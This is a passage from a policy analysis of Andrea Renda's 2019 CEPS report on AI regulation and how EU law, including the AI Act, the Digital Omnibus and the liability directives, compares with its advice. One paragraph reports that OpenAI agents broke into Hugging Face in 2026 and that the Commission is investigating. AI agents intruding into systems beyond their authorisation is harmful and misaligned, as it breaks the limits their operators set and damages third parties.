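Renda asks for strict liability but also calls the existing EU framework "largely adequate". The two positions are compatible because the EU already had relative strict liability for products. Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, the producer of a defective product must pay for the damage even without proof of fault, subject to certain defences. Renda wants the Commission to clarify how the Directive applies to AI, including which damage counts as foreseeable, when a producer can rely on the state of the art as a defence, and what counts as misuse.

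One of the points Renda lists for clarification is whether the Directive covered AI sold as an online service, which is how companies often sell it. Including these services would be a substantial change because it would extend strict liability to a large part of the industry. The self-driving car example also goes beyond the Directive, which makes the producer liable, not the operator, although he notes that strict liability commonly applies to driving.

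The exception for unforeseeable harm is the weakest part of the proposal. Renda writes that victims should always receive adequate compensation, but he also says some AI systems surprise their own developers. If developers can avoid liability for harm they could not foresee, people harmed by the least predictable systems may receive nothing. Liability insurance would not help them, because it pays only when the insured company is liable.

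The Directive also offers little protection against discrimination, since it covers personal injury and damage to private property. A job applicant rejected by a biased algorithm has suffered neither. Renda relied on liability to deal with unintended discrimination, which would require a broader definition of damage or a different law. He noted only that the Commission was prepared to update the definition if necessary.

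### Data, research and "Mission IT"

Renda thought that many of the problems people attributed to AI were really about data. He reports that members agreed that governments should publish large datasets in formats that machine-learning software can use, and that the EU should allow text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, for commercial purposes as well as research. They also agreed that the EU should fund techniques that protect privacy while allowing companies to use data.

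The group opposed a general duty to share data. Advocates of sharing point out that many companies can use the same dataset without depleting it. Renda replied that companies would invest less in collecting data if they had to hand it to competitors. He accepted compulsory access in some cases involving dominant companies, and favoured voluntary sharing in sectors such as healthcare and energy. He also warned that forced sharing could help the wrong companies. For example, EU payment law required banks to open their systems to newcomers but did not require technology giants to share their own data in return.

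On investment, the report cites McKinsey's estimates that in 2016 Europe invested at most €3.2 billion in AI, while Asia invested at least twice as much and North America at least €12.1 billion. The Task Force concluded that Europe should not try to compete with the United States, China, Japan and South Korea on every front. Europe could try to lead in manufacturing, healthcare, transport and finance, and should catch up in cybersecurity and defence for strategic reasons. It would have to follow in consumer services, which American and Chinese companies dominated.

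Europe published a lot of AI research but lost researchers to better-paid jobs, often in the United States. Renda wanted better university funding, clearer careers, easier visas and courses that combine computer science with the social sciences. He also supported a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. It would connect national laboratories to a strong central hub, as a network called CLAIRE had proposed.

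Renda's larger plan for coordinating this work was "Mission IT". The EU was preparing "missions" for its next research programme, each with a concrete goal and a manager who had wide discretion. Renda thought AI alone was too general for a mission, so he proposed one on the digital transformation of industry and society. A possible target was to retrain half of the EU workforce by 2024. An agency or portfolio manager would coordinate research on AI, computing and networks, help small firms use the results, develop standards and keep the ethics guidelines current. He modelled the manager's role on DARPA, the American defence research agency. He did not estimate what the mission would cost, and meeting the retraining target would have meant reaching more than 100 million people in about five years.

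Renda welcomed the Commission's Coordinated Plan, including its aim of €20 billion a year in AI investment over the next decade. He mainly criticised it for not connecting AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, the area where he thought Europe could best distinguish itself.

### Did industry shape the advice?

Business groups asked for much the same approach to regulation. In its *Artificial Intelligence recommendations* (2019), BusinessEurope, the European employers' confederation, called for the EU to apply existing law first, warned against a one-size-fits-all framework and asked for legal certainty on liability. DIGITALEUROPE (2019), a technology trade association, wanted "agile, evidence and risk-based policy-making". Both papers show an outlook shared with Renda's report, but they came out months after it, so they cannot have been his sources.

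Other groups in Brussels wanted firmer rules. IndustriAll, a European trade union federation, wrote in January 2019 that the EU must regulate gaps in accountability, possible misuse of AI in personnel decisions, and data monopolies. Renda discussed similar risks but proposed only voluntary good practice for most private employers and advised against stricter general rules on access to data.

He also made proposals that would cost companies money. Extending strict liability to AI services would expose their providers to more claims, and some companies would have to buy insurance. Suppliers to public bodies would have to meet Level 3. Industry could resist even limited help for claimants, as BusinessEurope showed in a later submission on product liability. It questioned whether consumers needed an easier burden of proof and asked for more studies.

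The positions Renda attributes to the Task Force suggest where members' support was strongest. They are monitored self-regulation, the rejection of public certification and the view that existing law needed no massive revision. He does not specifically attribute relative strict liability to the Task Force. This pattern fits a group drawn mostly from business, but Renda's own views could also explain it. He had published on private regulation with the legal scholar Fabrizio Cafaggi in 2012 and 2014, and his account of co-regulation draws on that work.

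Criticism of CEPS's funding predates the Task Force. The most detailed account is *Thinking allowed?* (2016), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group counted at least 20 encounters between CEPS and Commission officials since December 2014, more than for any other think tank. The Commission supplied 45% of CEPS's income, and membership fees made up about 18% of its 2016 budget. Companies paid €6,000 to €18,000 a year, or €30,000 for the top tier, and CEPS offered them direct contact with EU decision-makers. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that CEPS was open about its members, but argued that CEPS gave companies credibility and access to policymakers.

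CEPS replied that it met officials to conduct research interviews and discuss its findings, and that it did not promote any specific interest. It said that none of its staff lobbied, and that it had declared lobbying costs below €9,999 only because the EU's register had no option for zero. It later declared far more. *Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS)*, its entry in the LobbyFacts database of lobbying declarations, lists €1,125,000 for 2017. The increase probably reflects a different counting method, since the register also covers indirect attempts to influence policy. For 2019, LobbyFacts lists €800,000 to €899,999 and warns that CEPS may have declared too much.

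CEPS also advertises a €30,000 premium membership to companies, with free access to task forces that write recommendations for policymakers.

Later critics focused on technology companies. *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected that these companies and think tanks often failed to disclose their ties. The two groups' list, copied in AALEP's *Think Tanks & NGOs and Big Tech Firms*, connects CEPS with Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple. Renda's annex openly lists the first three as employers of Task Force members. *The Lobby Network* (2021) describes three common industry arguments, that regulation hurts small firms, holds back innovation and helps China. Renda uses milder versions of these arguments, but they were common in EU policy debates, and the study concedes that their impact is "hard to measure".

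None of this shows that a company changed Renda's text. His report contains no minutes, earlier drafts or written comments, and the only objection it attributes to unnamed members is to the long list of requirements in the Draft Guidelines. The choice of participants may have mattered more than any edit. Renda names no member who argued for compulsory certification or a deadline for stronger rules, and the group included no consumer organisation or trade union that might have done so.

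## How was the report received, and how does EU law compare with its advice?

Libraries and policy websites list the report without evaluating it. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in the EU, posted a notice titled *Centre for European Policy Studies* that contains only the report's title and opening lines. European Sources Online, a library database, reprints the back-cover summary of Renda's report. A University of Pittsburgh archive offers a copy, with the start of Renda's introduction as the abstract. These entries made the report easier to find, but they do not show how many officials or scholars used it.

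CEPS's notice for a later task force, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, repeats Renda's hope that AI can "promote a better society and a more sustainable future". That task force published its report, CEPS (2021), in May 2021.

### From voluntary guidelines to a law

The Expert Group published its policy and investment recommendations on 26 June 2019. According to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*, the group wanted risk-based governance and a comprehensive mapping of the relevant EU laws. In February, Renda had similarly proposed that obligations depend on how people use a system and that the Commission review existing law before adding to it.

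As a member of the Expert Group, Renda could argue for both ideas, but other organisations also saw their own advice in the result. COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU, wrote in *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges?* that the document highlighted some of COMECE's earlier recommendations.

The EU soon moved beyond voluntary guidelines. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for Commission president, promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. That left no time for the monitoring period Renda had proposed, because the final Guidelines were only three months old and it was too early to judge their effect. The Commission published a White Paper in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

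Renda helped to prepare that proposal by leading the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission ordered for its impact assessment. Five other CEPS researchers worked on it with staff from the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The team reviewed the risks of AI and other countries' policies, estimated the cost of regulation, and analysed responses to the White Paper, including 408 position papers.

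Some of the findings are in tension with the 2019 report. Renda and colleagues found evidence that inadequate civil liability rules worsened AI's safety and liability risks. Two years earlier, Renda had called the existing framework "largely adequate", though in need of clarification. The team also warned that unintended discrimination could have far-reaching effects, whereas Renda's Level 1 had prohibited only discrimination by design. But the study had twelve other authors, so its findings are weak evidence that Renda himself changed his mind.

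### The dispute over compliance costs

The study estimated what companies would pay to meet five requirements, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. Its best-known figure was a 17% extra cost for an AI system whose maker did not already meet any of them.

The Center for Data Innovation, part of a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry, used the study to attack the proposal. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. A small firm with €10 million in turnover would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits.

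CEPS replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had misused its numbers:

- The Center applied the 17% to all AI spending, but the main requirements covered only high-risk systems. The study assumed that these were 10% of the total, and the Commission expected 5% to 15%.
- Most companies would pay less than 17%, because they already did some of what the law required, such as checking that a system was accurate.
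- The Center counted whole sectors as high-risk, about 35% of the economy by value. In education, for example, the proposal covered only systems that assess students or decide who is admitted.
- The €400,000 was probably the sum of two estimates: up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The study's range for the first began at €193,000, and a company that already had such a system would not pay for a new one.

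CEPS has the stronger argument about the total, because the 10% assumption alone would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion. However, CEPS was defending its own work and acknowledged that researchers could reasonably dispute the assumption. The €400,000 figure is also a plausible first-year maximum for a firm starting from nothing, and CEPS agreed that such costs mattered to small firms. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticised the Commission's cost analysis and discussed the Center's objections.

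The disputed total of €31 billion appeared again in a headline in March 2026, after the proposal had become law. The article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, was written by the head of DIGITALEUROPE and argued that makers of high-tech machines and medical devices needed relief from the Act (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026).

### The AI Act and the 2019 advice

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. The EU has since amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the Omnibus the first substantive amendment to the Act. The table compares Renda's advice with the law as of December 2026.

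| Subject | Renda's advice in 2019 | EU law in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | A list in voluntary guidelines, including autonomous weapons | Nine binding prohibitions, with military AI exempt | Went further, but dropped the weapons ban |
| Risky private uses | Good practice, with stronger measures if it failed | Binding duties for high-risk uses, starting in December 2027 | Went further |
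| Certification | No public certification | Compulsory conformity assessment for high-risk systems | Went further |
| Standards | No mandatory standards | Voluntary standards with legal advantages | Broadly followed |
| Sandboxes | Trials for AI that raises ethical concerns | At least one sandbox for each member state | Followed |
| Sustainable AI | Compulsory in public procurement and services | No equivalent duty | Dropped |
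| General-purpose models | No specific proposal | Binding duties for developers | Went further |
| Product liability | Strict liability with exceptions, and clearer rules for AI services | Strict liability extended to software | Followed |
| Other liability for AI | No need to prove fault | No EU-wide AI liability law | Dropped |

#### Prohibited uses

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, including those on social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building facial recognition databases from images scraped indiscriminately from the internet. The Omnibus added the ninth ban, which takes effect in December 2026 and covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

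Renda's recommendations listed three of these subjects as only "borderline": social scoring, predictive policing and facial recognition. Lawmakers banned social scoring and some uses of the other two. Police may not use AI to predict, from profiling alone, that someone will commit a crime. They may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances, such as a terrorist threat. That exception fits Renda's view that the technology was too useful against terrorism to give up.

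The Act has no counterpart to his firmest prohibition, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. It also does not specifically ban fully delegating life-or-death decisions to AI, but it does require human oversight of high-risk systems.

#### High-risk uses

The Act's high-risk category includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Its suppliers must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Many of these duties resemble Renda's Level 2, which he would have left voluntary for private companies.

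Renda relied mainly on liability after the harm, whereas the Act requires the supplier to look for bias before selling the system. In a case like Xerox's recruiting algorithm, protection under the Act therefore does not depend on a rejected applicant going to court.

The high-risk rules that would protect applicants were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Until then, people affected by these systems have to rely mostly on older laws, such as the GDPR and the rules against discrimination.

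EU law follows the report's Level 3 advice less closely than its Level 2 advice. The Act encourages voluntary codes on matters such as environmental sustainability, but it does not require public bodies to buy AI that serves the Sustainable Development Goals.

#### Standards and certification

A supplier must show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before putting it on the market, and then attach the EU's CE mark. Many suppliers may do this assessment themselves, but some biometric systems and regulated products need an outside body to assess them. The result is close to the "EU AI mark" that Renda considered but did not choose.

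Standards remain formally voluntary, but the law presumes that a company complies if it follows the EU's harmonised standards, which gives companies a strong reason to use them. Renda had feared that setting standards too early would cause lock-in, but the standards came too late. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, put the number of planned standards at about 35 and estimated that a company would need six to twelve months to implement one. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, links the Act's problems to late standards and to member states' delays in naming the authorities that would enforce it.

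These delays lend some support to Renda's caution about regulating early. He had also worried that an early rule would be hard to reverse, but the EU approved the postponement about eight months after the Commission proposed it. The delays do not show that companies would have adopted good practice voluntarily.

#### Sandboxes and overlapping rules

Renda supported sandboxes, and the Act requires member states to set them up, though companies can choose whether to take part. Proposals for the Omnibus also included an EU-level sandbox under the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, according to the legal network GALA. Renda had wanted companies to prove the value of some products in trials before selling them. The Act uses conformity assessment for this purpose, and a sandbox mainly helps a company prepare for that assessment.

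Two changes in the Omnibus address problems that Renda raised. He warned against duplicating the rules for sectors such as banking and healthcare, and SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) reports that the amendments clarify how the Act fits with sectoral law. He also noted that the GDPR's limits on collecting data could hinder experiments. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Industry groups and regulators had their own reasons to seek such changes, so the changes do not show that lawmakers used his report.

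### General-purpose models

The report's largest omission is the general-purpose model, a single system that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The glossary includes GPT, but as an abbreviation for "General Purpose Technology". OpenAI announced GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, the day before Renda's report came out.

Renda foresaw part of the market when he suggested that small firms might buy pre-trained algorithms. A flaw in one pre-trained model can spread to every product built on it, which is a reason to regulate the model's developer as well as the final use.

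Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers to document their general-purpose models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. A code of practice describes how they can comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one of its commitments, under which a company must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that it works. Because the code is a voluntary way to meet binding legal duties, this part of the system resembles the co-regulation that Renda had kept as a fallback.

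The Commission has begun to use its powers and is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research at a meeting in November.

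Renda's description of AI as "narrow" no longer fits such systems. By late 2026 one model could write software, work on research mathematics, interpret images and act as an agent. Renda was right that general intelligence was not imminent in 2019, but he tied it too closely to human-like awareness. Models have become far more general without anyone having to settle whether they are conscious, and the regulatory problem comes from their range of abilities.

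### Liability

The EU came closest to Renda's advice in the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024. The directive keeps strict liability for defective products and states that software is a product, including AI supplied as an online service. Renda had asked the Commission to clarify this point. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Under the Directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This helps claimants in cases like the Uber crash. But a producer can still generally escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, and the Directive does not compensate people for discrimination alone. Renda's proposal had both gaps.

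A second law, the AI Liability Directive, could have addressed discrimination. The Commission proposed it in September 2022, together with the product rules. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that a company's fault caused their harm. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, called the overall approach "half-hearted". The directive differed from Renda's advice because victims would still have had to prove fault in most cases.

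The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. It saw "no foreseeable agreement" among lawmakers, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, and left open whether to try another approach. A study for the European Parliament then recommended strict liability for companies that supply or use high-risk AI. As Inside Privacy explains, these companies would not be able to defend themselves by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. This would be stricter than the relative strict liability Renda had proposed.

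The agent hacks revived the argument over liability in October 2026. Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for a new liability law, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted the law to cover testing and development too. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also treats harm before commercial release as part of the debate. Product liability suits such cases poorly because the system may not yet be on the market.

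### What do Renda and CEPS say now?

CEPS now argues that the EU needs more liability law. In a February commentary, CEPS (2025) rejected the idea that liability rules were just more red tape. Later that year it set up another task force, chaired by Renda, with four meetings planned between June and October. The announcement, *The European approach to liability for the AI Age*, calls the lack of a harmonised regime "a critical gap" and proposes EU-wide minimum standards. It mentions algorithmic discrimination and economic loss, which the product rules largely leave out, and harm from systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. It leaves open whether liability should depend on fault.

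This goes beyond the 2019 report, in which Renda mostly wanted to clarify existing law. But his preference for strict liability shows that he already accepted binding rules in this area, so the difference is how much new EU legislation CEPS considers necessary.

CEPS also returned to the subject of investment in 2026, when it announced a task force on the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's plan to increase the use of AI in eleven sectors. In the prospectus, CEPS calls the strategy ambitious but objects that it has no dedicated budget. The task force will start with healthcare, transport and government. Renda had listed the first two among the sectors in which he thought Europe could lead. CEPS also asks again whether AI should augment workers instead of replacing them. The prospectus presents the project mainly as a matter of competitiveness and European control over technology, whereas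 Renda had emphasised sustainable development.

In January 2025, the Commission also announced a "CERN for AI", an idea Renda had supported. It later launched RAISE, which provides resources for AI in science. According to a later CEPS paper, the research network CLAIRE and the Commission's scientific advisers had made similar proposals.

This does not show that Renda has changed his mind about mandatory rules in general. He led a study that supported the AI Act's preparation, but it was commissioned work, not a personal endorsement. The new task forces treat the Act as part of the existing legal framework, which they could do whether or not he had changed his mind. He could also accept the Act without renouncing his 2019 position, since he had recommended voluntary guidelines only as a first step.
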